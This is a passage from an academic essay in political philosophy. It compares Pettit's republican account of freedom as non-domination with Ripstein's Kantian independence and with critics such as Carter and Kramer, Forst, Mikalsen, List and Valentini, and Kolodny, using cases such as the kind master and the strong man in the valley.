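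It follows that there can be interference without domination. A government that its citizens control interferes with them when it taxes them, but it doesn't dominate them. Pettit ranks their position above that of a slave whom nobody interferes with, since a fair law only conditions the citizen's freedom while the master's power compromises the slave's. Quentin Skinner, the Cambridge historian who did most to recover the republican idea of liberty, treats interference and domination as equally opposed to freedom, so he wouldn't rank either position above the other. In support of his ranking, Pettit points out that republican writers said little against fair laws and a great deal against gentle masters. Algernon Sidney, a seventeenth-century English republican, wrote that "he is a slave who serves the best and gentlest man in the world."

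### From free choices to free persons

Everyone is at someone else's mercy in some choices, but it would be absurd to call everyone a slave. So Pettit needs to say when domination in particular choices makes a person unfree.

Pettit treats being a free person as a status. People have it when they are adequately secure, and as secure as everyone else, in a particular set of choices that he calls the basic liberties. He doesn't measure a person's freedom by adding up their undominated choices, because everyone would then have a different total, whereas republicans have always thought of free persons as equals in their freedom. He also thinks the sum would be very hard to work out, given all the ways in which domination varies.

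Pettit's basic liberties are the choices that matter for living well in a given society and that the society can secure for everyone at once. He sets two conditions. First, people must be able to exercise the liberty at the same time, which rules out a liberty to take whatever one likes or to drive on either side of the road. Second, the liberty must still be worth having when others exercise it. Everyone in a hall could speak at once, but nobody would benefit, so meetings have rules for taking turns.

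Pettit's examples of liberties include freedom of thought, speech, religion and association, and the freedom to move house, change jobs, and own and trade things under accepted rules. He lists only general liberties because they cover the more specific ones. Freedom of speech, for example, includes the freedom to criticize the bus service. The list differs between ancient Rome and a modern city, and legislators and judges have to settle the details.

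Growing mushrooms in the shade of someone else's garage is a poor candidate for Pettit's list of basic liberties, because if everyone had a secure liberty to keep whatever shade they were using, nobody could count on being able to pull down a building. The garage owner may dominate one of his neighbour's choices, but he doesn't make her an unfree person. Pettit therefore reaches a verdict close to Ripstein's, though his argument takes more steps.

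Pettit, like Ripstein, ends up relying on law. He can define domination without mentioning anyone's rights, but his definition of a free person depends on a list of protected choices that somebody has to draw up. In England, for example, a building's owner can acquire a right to the light a window has received for twenty years, and a legislature could protect shade in the same way if enough people needed it to grow mushrooms.

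### How much security is enough

No law can make interference impossible. Even the best-run republics have burglars, and a rich man can usually find some way to make a poor man's life difficult. If freedom required perfect safety, nobody would be free, so Pettit requires only adequate security, which he measures by what he calls the eyeball test. People are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to each other because of the other's power to interfere.

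The test concerns people's reasons, not their feelings. A very timid person who trembles in front of a shop assistant passes, because the assistant has no power over him. A defiant slave who stares his master down fails, because he has every reason to be afraid. Someone who defers to a man because she wants him to love her also passes, since her reason for deferring isn't his power to interfere.

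Security therefore comes in degrees, but a person counts as free once they have enough of it. Pettit allows for large differences above that threshold. One free person may travel by private plane and another by bus, so long as neither has to stay in the other's favour. Law need not provide all the protection. The prospect of being shunned by his neighbours may be enough to stop a rich man from bullying people, and some penalties are too trivial to require any protection.

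According to Pettit, prisoners can also be free persons if they still live under the same system of protection as everyone else, even though their own actions have led it to restrain them. His account gives a more natural description of the burglar in Valentini's objection to Ripstein. The burglar has lost many choices, but he keeps his standing as someone the guards may not treat as they please.

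The eyeball test is vaguest where it is most needed. Whether I have good reason to fear somebody seems to depend partly on how likely he is to hurt me. If a slave knew for certain that his master would never interfere, it isn't obvious what he would have to fear. Pettit would answer that he still has reason to defer, because everything he does depends on the master's will. But a slave who was certain wouldn't need to please his master to keep that will friendly. The test is useful for judging how much protection people need from ordinary, changeable human beings, but less useful for judging a master who can't change.

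### The probability objection

Carter and Kramer think that the probability of interference can explain everything that Pettit explains by the power to interfere. They hold a pure negative view of freedom, on which people are unfree to do something only if someone else prevents them from doing it. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, explains that they don't deny that the two concepts differ, only that the difference affects our judgements about how free a person is or which institutions would make people freer.

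On their view, a threat leaves the worker free to criticise the government but not to do so and keep her job, a combination that might otherwise have been open to her. They can therefore count the threat as a loss of freedom without saying, as Pettit does, that it replaces an option. An employer who never threatens anybody might still fire her for speaking, and the more likely he is to do so, the less likely it is that she can both speak and keep her job. If he is very unlikely to fire her, she has lost very little freedom. They think his power matters because powerful people tend to use their power, and once we have estimated how likely he is to use it, the power itself makes no further difference to her freedom.

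This is a serious objection because Carter and Kramer can make it and still condemn slavery as strongly as Pettit does, since real masters interfered constantly. They would also support many of the same laws, since a law against political dismissals makes such dismissals rarer. Moen argues that they are right about Pettit's version of republican freedom, because giving people the protection it requires also promotes pure negative freedom. He thinks republicans can escape this conclusion only by narrowing what counts as interference and shaping citizens' preferences so that citizens stay committed to protecting one another. He doubts that this suits a society whose members want to live in many different ways.

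Pettit answers with a version of the point about the slave who learns to please his master. Suppose the worker laughs at her employer's jokes, admires his children and lets him win at golf, until there is almost no chance that he will fire her. If unfreedom depends on the probability of interference, she has made herself free by flattering him. Pettit thinks this is as absurd as saying that a prisoner can free himself by learning to enjoy prison. In a 2011 article about Berlin, he argues that since Berlin denies that people can become free by adapting their wishes to their situation, he should also deny that they can become free by ingratiating themselves with whoever controls it.

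Carter and Kramer can again answer by appealing to combinations of actions. The flatterer is free to criticise the government and keep her job, but only if she keeps flattering. An independent-minded worker elsewhere can do both without flattering. So Carter and Kramer can agree that flattery hasn't given her what the other worker has, and explain why without mentioning unused power. This is a good answer, and it probably covers most real flatterers, since they have to keep flattering.

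An employer might become so fond of an employee that she could be rude to him for the rest of her career without any danger. No combination of actions is then closed to her, so on the probability view she is as free as anyone. Pettit separates the concern that someone will probably interfere with her, which lessens as the employer grows fonder of her, from the concern that she is under his power, which stays the same however unlikely he is to use it. As Goldwater describes the dispute, Carter and Kramer think we learn that slaves are unfree by looking at how masters behave, while Pettit thinks unfreedom is part of what being a slave means.

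The flattery argument is therefore strongest against someone who already shares Berlin's intuition about the prisoner. Carter and Kramer can accept that intuition, because the contented prisoner still can't leave, yet say that the worker with the devoted employer can speak. Pettit has to convince them that being able to speak isn't enough for freedom when her employer could stop her, even if he never will.

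## What Pettit and Ripstein say of each other, and the Kantian republicans

Pettit has argued mainly with people who think that a slave with a kind master is free. He has engaged less with Ripstein, who agrees with him that the slave is unfree. They mention each other's work briefly, seem never to have debated at length, and have left much of the detailed comparison to others.

In *Two Republican Traditions* (2013), Pettit separates the older republican tradition, which he calls Italian–Atlantic, from a Franco-German one that began with Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Kant. He thinks Kant kept the ideal of freedom as non-domination, and he cites Ripstein as an authority on its place in Kant's legal thought. He objects to Kant's politics, especially the view that an undivided sovereign should protect this freedom.

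Pettit makes the same identification in his reply to Rainer Forst, a Frankfurt political philosopher who has developed his own Kantian republicanism. He quotes Kant's statement of the innate right and reads it as expressing his own view that free persons need equal security in a range of basic liberties. He reads Kant's condition that each person's freedom must coexist with everyone else's in the same way.

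A Kantian could object that the condition serves a different purpose in Kant. Pettit needs it to pick out which choices a society should protect, whereas Ripstein uses it to settle who may decide what happens to each person's body and belongings. On Ripstein's account, a man may therefore take down his own garage whether or not garages matter to a good life.

By 2026, Pettit had set Kantian claims aside in a footnote, where he refers readers to Widmer for a recent account of "Kantian republicanism, as we might call it." In another note, he explains that he prefers the old word "independency" for the republican ideal because "independence" suggests to him that a person needs nothing from anyone. He means only that they don't depend on another's will. Kant doesn't mean self-sufficiency either, so Pettit's choice of word doesn't mark a disagreement with him.

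In *Redistribution in the Kantian State*, Mikalsen (2025) cites two pages of Ripstein's *Force and Freedom* for the similarity between independence and non-domination.

The likeness may extend beyond Kant's politics. Kleingeld, in *Me, My Will, and I* (2020), argues that Kant also uses the republican definition of freedom, as the opposite of slavery or dependence, when he calls the will free. Readers usually take him to mean that natural causes don't determine the will. If Kleingeld is right, Ripstein didn't make Kant sound republican by choosing convenient passages. But two people can agree that slavery is the opposite of freedom and still disagree about which feature of slavery makes it so.

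### Kant's passive citizens

Kant is an awkward ally for republicans because he denies full citizenship to people who depend on working for others. In the Doctrine of Right he gives citizens three attributes. They obey only laws they have consented to, they recognise no one among the people as a superior who can bind them without being bound in return, and they are self-sufficient, owing their living to their own rights and powers and not to another person's choice (6:314). People who lack the third attribute are "passive" citizens, who have the law's protection but can't vote.

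Kant's examples of passive citizens, who may not vote, include apprentices, domestic servants, children, all women, private tutors and the woodcutter he hires to work in his yard. A schoolteacher may vote, and so may a European blacksmith who puts his products up for sale, but a blacksmith in India who takes his tools to people's houses and works on iron there may not. Kant says that passive citizens' dependence is "in no way opposed to their freedom and equality as human beings" (6:315), and that anyone must be able to work his way up to active citizenship. An apprentice could do so by becoming a master craftsman, but it is harder to see how a woman could.

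Pettit objects that Kant accepted economic dependence and then denied full citizenship to the dependants. When an employer can dismiss a worker for her political opinions, Pettit wants to reduce the employer's power, whereas Kant would leave it in place and take away the worker's vote.

Still, Pettit doesn't think this disqualifies Kant's theory. In his reply to Forst, he points out that older republicans also tended to exclude anyone who wasn't male and propertied, and he proposes that we ignore the "culturally specific blind spots" of both traditions. This seems right about the exclusion of women, but less convincing about the rest of the list. Favouring stationary blacksmiths over travelling ones is not a common prejudice, so Kant seems to have had a reason for drawing the line where he did.

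Widmer (2025), in *Kant's republican account of citizenship*, suggests that Kant's reason was republican. She accepts that the distinction reflects sexist and classist prejudices, but argues that he introduced it to secure a state governed by non-arbitrary laws. This would explain why he cared about citizens' civic character and their ability to contest domination. A servant who will lose his bed and board if he displeases his master is badly placed to oppose a law that suits the master, and if he votes as he is told, the master in effect votes twice.

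Even if that was Kant's aim, the result fails by Pettit's standard. Pettit says that people must share equally in control over whoever makes the laws, because otherwise those with more control dominate those with less. Kant's passive citizens live under laws that other people make. To stop each master from using his servant's vote, Kant puts all the servants under the masters as a group. A secret ballot would have addressed that worry without denying servants the vote. Widmer can accept this, since she is arguing about Kant's aim, and he could have had a republican aim but chosen a bad means to it.

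On another interpretation of the same passage, the two blacksmiths differ in who owns the iron. The travelling blacksmith brings his own tools but works on other people's metal, so he can use his skill only when someone lets him. The European blacksmith works his own metal and sells what he makes. This interpretation doesn't depend on how servants would vote. A rich man may well be more partial than his cook, and Kant says nothing in the passage about timid or bribable voters.

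Ownership of the iron matters because of Kant's account of just laws. He argues that a person can't wrong himself by what he decides for himself, so laws wrong nobody if everyone who makes them is deciding for himself as well as for everyone else. A man whose working powers are at someone else's disposal doesn't meet this condition. He may be fearless and vote as he likes, but when he votes on work, he is deciding about powers that another person controls.

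On this interpretation, Kant's citizens can rely on one another for trade and still be independent. The European blacksmith needs customers and buys his bread and cloth from other people, but he doesn't need any private person's permission to work. The same distinction separates the schoolteacher from the private tutor. Both are paid for their work, but the teacher serves the public and the tutor serves a family. If Kant had been worried only about obsequious voters, he should have worried about the teacher too, who has good reason to please the government.

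This interpretation takes its whole framework from Kant, including the idea that a public power lets people rely on one another without having one another as masters. It shares Pettit's view that needing someone's permission is a problem however the dependent person feels about it. But it gives up the republican explanation of the exclusions, which is that independence matters because it makes people better at resisting power. It also makes the vote less useful as a remedy. If a worker can't legislate for himself until he controls the means of his work, giving him the vote doesn't help, and the remedy is to change who owns those means.

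Kant's premise looks too strong, though. Laws also govern a worker's speech, marriage and religion, and he can legislate for himself about these regardless of who owns his materials. A democrat can therefore support giving him the vote immediately and still consider his dependence at work an injustice.

### Independence as a limit on what the state may do

Mikalsen wants to show that Kant's theory condemns much of the economic dependence that Kant himself tolerated. He calls his position "deontic-republican." "Deontic" means freedom sets limits on how people and states may pursue their goals, whatever those goals are.

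He finds two republican ideas in Ripstein and in Ernest Weinrib and Helga Varden, who read Kant in a similar way. They treat freedom as a person's standing in relation to others, and they think people can have it only under public law. Pettit similarly describes freedom in *Republicanism* as a status that exists only under a suitable legal regime.

Mikalsen then sets out two differences. The first is that Pettit, in 1997, was concerned with people's interests, while Kant was concerned with their choices. Mikalsen gives the example of a doctor who, like Ripstein's dentist, treats patients without asking. The treatment may serve interests that the patients themselves recognise, but the doctor has still drawn them into a purpose they didn't choose.

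Louis-Philippe Hodgson, another Kantian, had turned this difference into an objection in 2010. If power does not reduce people's freedom when its holder is forced to track their interests, then a paternalist who is reliably forced to do so does not reduce their freedom either. Hodgson finds this conclusion implausible and thinks Kant avoids it, because Kant understands freedom as setting one's own purposes.

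The objection works against Pettit's 1997 wording, which Mikalsen also uses. It works less well against the later control test, under which a trustee has arbitrary power over a beneficiary even if a court makes the trustee act in her interests.

The second difference is about what freedom requires of a state. Pettit treats non-domination as a good that the state should promote by whatever means work best. Mikalsen sides with Kant, who asks people only to pursue their purposes without impairing the freedom of others, not to promote freedom. Kant sets one limit on what people may do even to themselves, which is that nobody may make himself a mere means for others. A man therefore can't sell himself into slavery, even to a kind buyer at a good price.

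Weinrib and Varden share Ripstein's view that the state must relieve poverty because poverty makes people dependent on others. Luke Davies objects that a poor man, unlike a man with nowhere to stand, still controls what little he has. Mikalsen replies that the poor man needn't be as badly off as the man with nowhere to stand. It is enough that the property system leaves him unable to sustain his independence. Mikalsen's reply helps Ripstein with the hungry man in the public park, who may use his body as he likes today but won't be able to for much longer without charity.

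Bo Fang's more basic objection is that Kant's idea of right disregards people's needs. On that idea, a poor man offered a hard bargain is free as long as nobody forces him to accept it. Mikalsen answers that the state shares responsibility for the position of people who have no land. When someone acquires a field, everyone else acquires a duty to stay off it, and the state enforces that duty. A private landowner has the right to ignore people without land, because he is entitled to his own purposes. The state may not ignore them, because it has no purposes of its own and exists only to let people live together on terms consistent with everyone's freedom.

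This is a good reply, but it has sweeping implications. Mikalsen says that a regime fails to establish a rightful condition at all if it leaves some people with no guaranteed legal access to the means of life. A government that left its poor entirely to private charity, as many have, would then lack the authority to rule. Kant was usually more forgiving, since he thought that people should obey even quite defective constitutions while their rulers improved them.

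Poor relief is the easier part of the case, because Kant endorses it. But he also says that people can be equal before the law while owning very unequal amounts, which seems to permit great wealth. To answer this, Mikalsen borrows two standards for judging a state from Jacob Weinrib, another interpreter of Kant. A state has authority if it replaces the private choices of the strong with public laws that protect everyone. It rules well only if it also keeps reforming itself towards a republic whose citizens make the laws together.

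Large fortunes may be compatible with the first standard but not the second. Mikalsen cites studies of American politics by Martin Gilens and Larry Bartels, who found that when rich citizens disagree with poor or middle-income ones, the rich have much more influence on policy. If so, a state that feeds everyone but lets the rich use their wealth to get the laws they want has authority over its citizens and still wrongs them. Mikalsen leaves open how much redistribution this requires. He also allows rulers to postpone, though not indefinitely, a reform that circumstances would defeat, such as a tax that would only drive money into tax havens.

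Mikalsen takes from Kant the priority of the innate right, as Love does, and the idea of the state as an agent with a single purpose. He takes the concern with dependence and with citizens' control over their laws from the republican tradition that Pettit revived. He gives up Pettit's goal of promoting non-domination, and with it a simple objection to private power as such. His argument for reducing inequality applies easily to an employer who can dismiss people for their politics, because that power distorts lawmaking, but it is less clear how it applies to one who can dismiss them for their haircuts. Mikalsen notes that Ripstein and Varden would let labour law prevent exploitation, but Pettit can object to the second employer without asking whether that employer exploits anyone.

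### A right to justification

Forst changes more than Mikalsen does, because he doesn't start from freedom. In *A Kantian Republican Conception of Justice as Nondomination*, Forst (2013) asks why Pettit offers a general theory of legitimate government without an idea of justice at its centre. The idea Forst supplies is that nobody should be subject to rules or arrangements that can't be properly justified to them as a free and equal person.

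On Forst's view, the kind master fails this test even if he has an excellent reason for everything he does. The slave must be able to demand the master's reasons and reject bad ones, and a slave has no standing to do either.

Forst has two criteria for a good enough reason. Nobody may claim something for themselves that they deny to others, and the reason must be one that everyone affected could share. Suppose landowners pass a law that only landowners may hunt, because they enjoy hunting. Their reason fails the first criterion because other people enjoy hunting too. Forst asks only whether someone could reasonably reject a law, not whether everyone agrees to it, since requiring agreement would let any stubborn person block it. He also gives the worst-off a qualified veto over arrangements that violate their standing as equals.

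Forst takes from Kant the idea that people both make the law and have to obey it, and from Pettit the view that domination is the central political evil. He gives up both freedom as the foundation and the Kantian starting point in what belongs to each person. This helps with Valentini's complaint that Ripstein has to know who owns what before he can say who is free, because Forst thinks people may demand reasons for the rules of ownership too. But the difficulty partly returns when people disagree about which reasons it is reasonable to reject.

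Forst objects that Pettit's focus on free choices isn't Kantian and that a right to respect can't rest on good consequences. He also thinks Pettit's citizens are too passive, because they rely on institutions to protect them when they should be agents who demand justification.

Pettit accepts part of the first criticism. He says he perhaps gave choice too large a role in *Republicanism* and later came to see particular free choices as important mainly because they make someone a free person. A free person must be able to claim a place as an equal, so Pettit does not object to the claim that everyone has a right to justification.

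Pettit answers the second by saying that respect is itself a good, and one that makes strict demands. To respect you, I must refrain from lying to you across a wide range of circumstances in which lying would benefit me. This brings him close to Forst's position, but if respect is a good, something else might occasionally outweigh it, and Forst thinks nothing could outweigh the right. Pettit replies that even a right not to be killed might give way if killing one person were the only way to save millions.

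Pettit replies to the charge of passivity with the eyeball test. He says the test naturally suggests that only the people living under a set of institutions can say whether they have reason to fear the rich or well connected. If the weaker citizens judge that they do, the institutions in their view need changing.

That reply is hard to reconcile with Pettit's view that people may be dominated without knowing it, or afraid without good reason. If so, their testimony is good evidence but not conclusive. His better answer is about democracy. If a benevolent elite wrote excellent laws that protected citizens from one another, the citizens would still depend on the elite remaining benevolent, so they must also share control over the lawmakers. That requires them to be active, since elections and legal challenges depend on citizens taking part.

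Pettit and Forst also use "arbitrary" differently. Forst calls power arbitrary when it lacks adequate justification, whereas Pettit treats arbitrariness as a matter of fact, as he does in his reply to McMahon. Pettit thinks this may be only a difference of wording, because both object to putting one person in charge of another, and that is what makes such power unjustifiable.

Forst's and Pettit's definitions may give different verdicts in practice. A ship's captain in a storm might have the power to order the passengers about as he pleases until the weather clears. If every passenger would accept the reasons for giving him this power, Forst has grounds for saying it isn't arbitrary. By Pettit's definition, the captain dominates them for as long as nothing checks him, even if the arrangement is the best one available. Pettit can still call the arrangement justified, but then, unlike Forst,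 he can't treat "dominated" and "wronged" as meaning the same thing.

Pettit ends his reply with a possible disagreement with Forst that he thinks neither of them has clearly addressed. It concerns whether democracy chooses laws because they will let people look one another in the eye, or whether the laws have that effect because democracy has chosen them. Pettit firmly takes the first view and suspects that Forst prefers the second.

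Suppose the citizens vote, after a fair and open debate, to let employers dismiss workers for their political opinions. Pettit can say both that the vote was fair and that the workers are now dominated. Someone who held the second view would find it harder to say what had gone wrong, but Forst could still ask whether the workers had been given reasons they couldn't reasonably reject.

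## First disagreement: whether unused power is enough to make people unfree

The kind master was both able and entitled to interfere with his slave. We have to separate the ability from the entitlement to see which one each account relies on.

Suppose the master who fell ill on his remote farm is paralysed, so that he is entitled to interfere but not able to. Suppose also that a family lives in a valley the police hardly ever visit, and a very strong man lives up the road. The law forbids him to touch the family or their belongings, but he would probably go unpunished if he did. He is able to interfere but not entitled to. The family's other neighbour, a frail old woman, is neither able nor entitled. None of these three people has ever interfered with anyone or intends to.

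| Who | Able to interfere? | Entitled to? | Ripstein's verdict | Pettit's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind master | Yes | Yes | The slave is unfree | The slave is unfree |
| Paralysed master | No | Yes | The slaves are unfree | He doesn't dominate them at present, though others may |
| Strong man in the valley | Yes | No | He has wronged nobody, but the family's rights aren't secure | The family is unfree |
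| Frail neighbour | No | No | The family is free in relation to her | The family is free in relation to her |

The paralysed master's slaves are unfree on the Kantian account because the law still gives him the authority to decide what their bodies are for. Kantians deny that he has any such right, since nobody can own a person, and they object that public law treats him as if he did.

For Pettit, a power to interfere is an ability, and this man has lost it. He might dominate his slaves again if he recovers, but he doesn't dominate them now. They still aren't free persons, because a passing slave-catcher could seize them and no court would protect them. But they are now in the power of the slave-catcher and the officers in town, rather than his.

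I don't think this case matters much. If the farm were so remote that no officer or slave-catcher would ever come, the master's legal title would be unenforceable, and a Kantian could reasonably doubt that the slaves were living under public law at all. Where the law is enforced, a master who is entitled to control his slaves is also able to, because officers will use force on his behalf.

The case of the strong man is harder and more common. Gang leaders, violent husbands and rich men whom the police are reluctant to confront all have abilities that the law forbids them to use, and an AI system might have such abilities on a much larger scale. On Pettit's account, the strong man dominates the family because he knows he could interfere with them at will and get away with it. On Ripstein's definition, however, people are independent if they decide what to use their own means for, and the strong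 man has not made that decision for the family. Without his asking, they may plan their walks to avoid him and send him part of their harvest to keep him friendly.

### Whether Ripstein uses two ideas of freedom

Kyla Ebels-Duggan, a philosopher at Northwestern University, thinks Ripstein doesn't keep to that definition. In *Arthur Ripstein Force and Freedom* (2011), her critical notice of the book, she argues that he moves between two ideas of freedom. As Zanitelli summarises her argument, Ripstein's official idea is normative, meaning that how free I am depends on what I am allowed to do. But some of his arguments work only with a descriptive idea, meaning that how free I am depends on what I am able to do. These include his arguments that people must leave the state of nature (Kant's term for life without public law), that the state must relieve poverty, and that it must provide public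 roads.

Ripstein's argument about roads starts from a person whose neighbours own all the land around her house. She needs their permission to visit anyone who lives beyond them, so they can decide whom she associates with. Ripstein says this would make them her masters. Ebels-Duggan replies that they have no authority over her friendships and are only refusing to let her use their land. This is like buying the last carton of milk and leaving none for her, and Ripstein thinks the milk buyer takes nothing that was hers. If she is unfree, it seems to be because of what she can't in fact do.

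But suppose the neighbours are friendly and always let her through. She can go wherever she likes, so someone who counts only actual obstacles would have no objection. Ripstein still objects, because she needs the permission of people who are entitled to refuse. His argument therefore seems to depend on an entitlement that the neighbours never use. Ebels-Duggan has found a gap in it, since the milk buyer also has an entitlement, and Ripstein needs to explain why the neighbours' entitlement makes them masters and the buyer's doesn't. I am less sure that Ripstein has switched from what people are allowed to do to what they are able to do.

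Ebels-Duggan prefers the descriptive idea that a person is free if she can move about in pursuit of her ends without other people fettering her. If we take this literally, the family in the valley and the slave of a kind master are both free, because nobody is fettering them. To reach Pettit's verdicts, she would also have to count fetters that someone could put on them at any moment.

Zanitelli also finds two ideas of freedom in Ripstein, but thinks Ripstein accepts both. Legal freedom is control over one's own things, and people can have it only under a legal system. Factual freedom is not depending on others in practice. A hermit who grows his own food could have factual freedom without any law, while a citizen with full rights could lose it through bad luck or a series of bad bargains.

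Ripstein says that ordinary factual dependence, such as the mushroom grower's on her neighbour's garage, "raises no issues of right," but that a destitute man's dependence does, because it is systematic. Ripstein thinks a state whose citizens depend on one another in this way can't represent them all. Zanitelli concludes from this that Ripstein has to put factual freedom first where the two kinds of freedom conflict.

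Zanitelli is writing about poverty and private law, but his reading clearly applies to the valley too. Everything the family does depends on the strong man leaving them alone, and this dependence looks as systematic as that of the destitute. If Ripstein objects to factual dependence caused by poverty, he should also object to it here, and he would then agree with Pettit.

A Kantian can resist this. The destitute man depends on others because the law entitles them to turn him away, and the state enforces that right. The strong man has no such right from the state. The argument about poverty therefore doesn't simply carry over to him, and Kantians who want to object to his power need a different one.

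The comparison also raises the question of how much dependence is too much. Zanitelli notes that Ripstein doesn't limit poor relief to what people need for "biological survival," so a person can be too dependent on others even if they can pursue a few purposes alone. Somebody then has to judge which purposes matter and how many are enough. Ripstein hoped to avoid that kind of judgement, whereas Pettit accepts it when he draws up his list of basic liberties.

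### What Kant's demand for assurance adds

Kant argues instead that I am not obliged to leave your possessions alone unless I am assured that you will leave mine alone, and that only a common will with the power to bind everyone can give that assurance (6:256). He writes that however well disposed people are, they can never be secure against violence from one another until they live under public law, because without it each has a right to do what seems right and good to him (6:312).

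So the strong man's good nature isn't enough for Kant either. If the police can't protect the family, their rights are not fully secure, even if the law grants them, and they can demand that the state do better. Zanitelli allows for this even in what he calls legal freedom, because he thinks rights remain provisional until courts have recognised and enforced them.

Pettit would have the family make the same demand. He says in his 2026 paper that when people suffer domination, the state may have to answer their complaint even if nobody is to blame, because only the state can put things right. In the valley case, then, the two accounts support the same remedy and nearly the same verdict.

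Pettit and Kant still object to different things. If the family's son grows up to be as strong as the man up the road, each household can punish any attack by the other, so neither can interfere at will. Pettit doesn't require all protection to come from law, so he can say that the domination has mostly gone if the balance of strength is stable enough. For Kant, the households are in the same condition as before, because when they disagree about where the boundary runs, neither has any more right than the other to settle it, and without a court they can only give way or fight.

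Assurance can also leave in place a power that Pettit wants to remove. When the state secures everybody's rights, it secures the garage owner's right to demolish his garage and, if the law allows it, an employer's right to dismiss a worker for her opinions. Kantians can't object to the employer's power on the ground that the worker's rights are insecure, because she has no right to the job. They may have other grounds for changing employment law, such as Mikalsen's argument about who gets to make the laws.

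*Domination and enforcement*, an article directed mainly against Pettit, questions whether a state can provide what both accounts ask of it. It imagines a society of morally perfect people who have no state. They never harm one another, but they could, so by republican reasoning they all dominate one another. A state could improve on this only by giving people control over potential dominators that didn't depend on anyone's willingness to cooperate. But a state consists of people, and it protects others only as long as enough of them are willing to do so. On this argument, we need states because we aren't angels, as James Madison thought, and not because freedom itself requires them.

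If the family in the valley can rely on a constable's willingness to do his job, why can't they rely on the strong man's decency? I think the republican answer is that the strong man can end his own decency by changing his mind, but he can't end the constable's willingness that way. A check only has to be independent of the will it is meant to check, not of everyone's will. This answer seems enough for the strong man's case, but it leaves open what to say about the constable.

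The article suggests in a footnote that similar points apply to Kant, but that the main part of his argument shows a need for common rules rather than for a single enforcer. This seems right, and it helps Kant's case, because even morally perfect neighbours could honestly disagree about a boundary and so need common rules.

### Robust freedom without a moral definition

Laura Valentini, who thinks Ripstein's account is circular, has helped to develop an alternative. *Freedom as independence* (List and Valentini 2016) defines freedom as the robust absence of relevant constraints on action. Despite the paper's title, this differs from Kant's independence because the definition doesn't depend on what people have a right to. It also avoids Pettit's disputed word "arbitrary."

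List and Valentini arrive at the view by sorting theories of freedom according to two questions. *Understanding freedom as independence* (2016), a blog post about their article, describes this as mapping the "logical space" of negative freedom. The first question is whether constraints must be absent only in fact, or robustly, meaning also in a range of nearby possibilities. The second is whether the definition is moralised, so that only certain constraints count, such as wrongful ones. Berlin requires only that constraints be absent in fact, and he doesn't moralise. The libertarian Robert Nozick does, because he thinks that people who act within their rights don't make others unfree. On List and Valentini's reading, Pettit's view is both robust and moralised. That leaves room for a robust view that isn't moralised.

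They count an obstacle as a constraint only if we could sensibly demand a justification for it, even if a perfectly good one exists. In the blog post's examples, it makes no sense to ask anybody to justify our need for oxygen, but an office manager who hints that anyone who wants promotion should wash his car at weekends should certainly have to justify the hint.

List and Valentini can therefore call the kind master's slave and the family in the valley unfree without asking who is entitled to what. The slave needs his master's approval to take a nap, even if he is sure to get it. But by the same reasoning, good laws also make people less free. A speed limit constrains drivers whether or not they control the government that sets it. A citizen who shares control of the laws is then no freer than a subject under the same laws who doesn't, contrary to Pettit's view.

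Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, argue that the view makes everyone unfree all the time. They imagine a man, Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife when he falls asleep. Whether he finishes his nap depends on her approval, just as a slave's nap depends on his master's. She is extremely unlikely to stab him, but the possible world in which she does is still close to ours, because it differs only in what she decides. The same is true of every driver who stops at a crossing and every waiter who could poison the soup.

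This follows from dropping two reasons for calling Mark free. A defender of non-interference can say that the stabbing is too improbable to reduce his freedom much. Pettit can say that Mark's wife doesn't have arbitrary power over him, because she couldn't use it with impunity. List and Valentini allow for different degrees of robustness, but Carter and Shnayderman answer that any standard low enough to count Mark as free would count the slave as free too.

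Pettit, however, thinks that a mugger dominates his victim even though the mugger may go to prison. So he can't hold that the prospect of punishment always stops a power from being arbitrary. He has to say that domination depends on how much the law and other checks protect the victim at the time, and that Mark has enough protection while someone alone in a dark street does not. This is plausible, but it means that "ability without entitlement" covers a wide range of cases, with Mark's wife near one end and the strong man near the other. Pettit gives no exact point at which domination becomes serious enough to make a person unfree, and relies on the eyeball test instead.

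Carter and Shnayderman also object that a stabbing surely makes its victim unfree whether or not the attacker gets away with it. Pettit can agree, because using the knife is interference, and he has never denied that such interference takes away freedom. He denies only that everyone who owns a knife has already taken away someone's freedom.

### Kolodny's challenge

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans and Kantians both misunderstand what is so bad about having a master. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that people object to standing below another person in a hierarchy, which he calls subordination, and that being exposed to someone's power is only part of this. According to Pettit, who discusses the book at length, Kolodny treats republicans and Kantians as "fellow travelers" who have noticed the right cases but misdescribed them.

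One person can subordinate another by having power over them, by having more power over third parties, or by receiving more regard without good reason. So a courtier whom nobody can harm may still be subordinate to another because the king listens only to the other man. Kolodny doesn't think every such inequality is objectionable. An inequality matters less when it is brief, confined to one part of life or easy to escape, or when the people involved are equals in some deeper way. Slavery and caste have none of these features.

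Greater power subordinates someone only if it also affects the relationship. Kolodny describes a man, Hyman, who has power over another, Loman. Hyman subordinates Loman if he uses the power, or if he welcomes it, for example by accepting gifts meant to placate him. He also subordinates Loman if Loman submits, by fearing what Hyman might do or feeling grateful for what he doesn't do. The strong man in the valley therefore subordinates the family if he enjoys the share of the harvest they send him. If he sends it back and they stop fearing him, he doesn't rank above them, even though he is just as strong.

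Kolodny objects that republicans worry too much about what might happen. He calls them "possibilists" and says their complaint about a well-behaved man is that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well." He adds an argument from the philosopher Thomas Simpson. Whatever a government does, some large enough group of people could band together and overpower you, so if the mere possibility of interference makes you unfree, you are always unfree.

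Pettit replies that Kolodny conflates two kinds of possibility. It is possible *for* the strong man to break into the family's house, because he exists, lives up the road and has the strength. It is also possible *that* twenty farmers from the next valley will one day form a gang and break in, but no gang yet exists for which this is possible. The family have reason to worry about each threat in proportion to its likelihood. Only in the strong man's case can they also object that they are already in someone's power. Pettit thinks their being in his power is as much a fact about the actual world as anything Kolodny points to.

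I think this refutes the argument about groups, but it is less decisive against Kolodny's main view. Kolodny can grant that power is an actual feature of a person and still ask why we should mind it when it makes no difference to how anyone lives. Pettit replies mostly with examples. He points out that "master" and "despot" have always been words for people with power over others, and that someone living under a despot surely complains of being at his mercy before complaining of ranking below him.

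Pettit's best example is Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, whose husband Torvald has legal power over her. Pettit argues that if subordination were the whole problem, it would be solved without any change in the law if Torvald were entirely goodwilled towards her and perhaps regretted his legal power. Nora would also have some duty to stop feeling submissive, and could blame herself if she didn't. By contrast, Pettit compares laws that protect people from domination to antibodies, which make a person immune whether or not she knows she has them.

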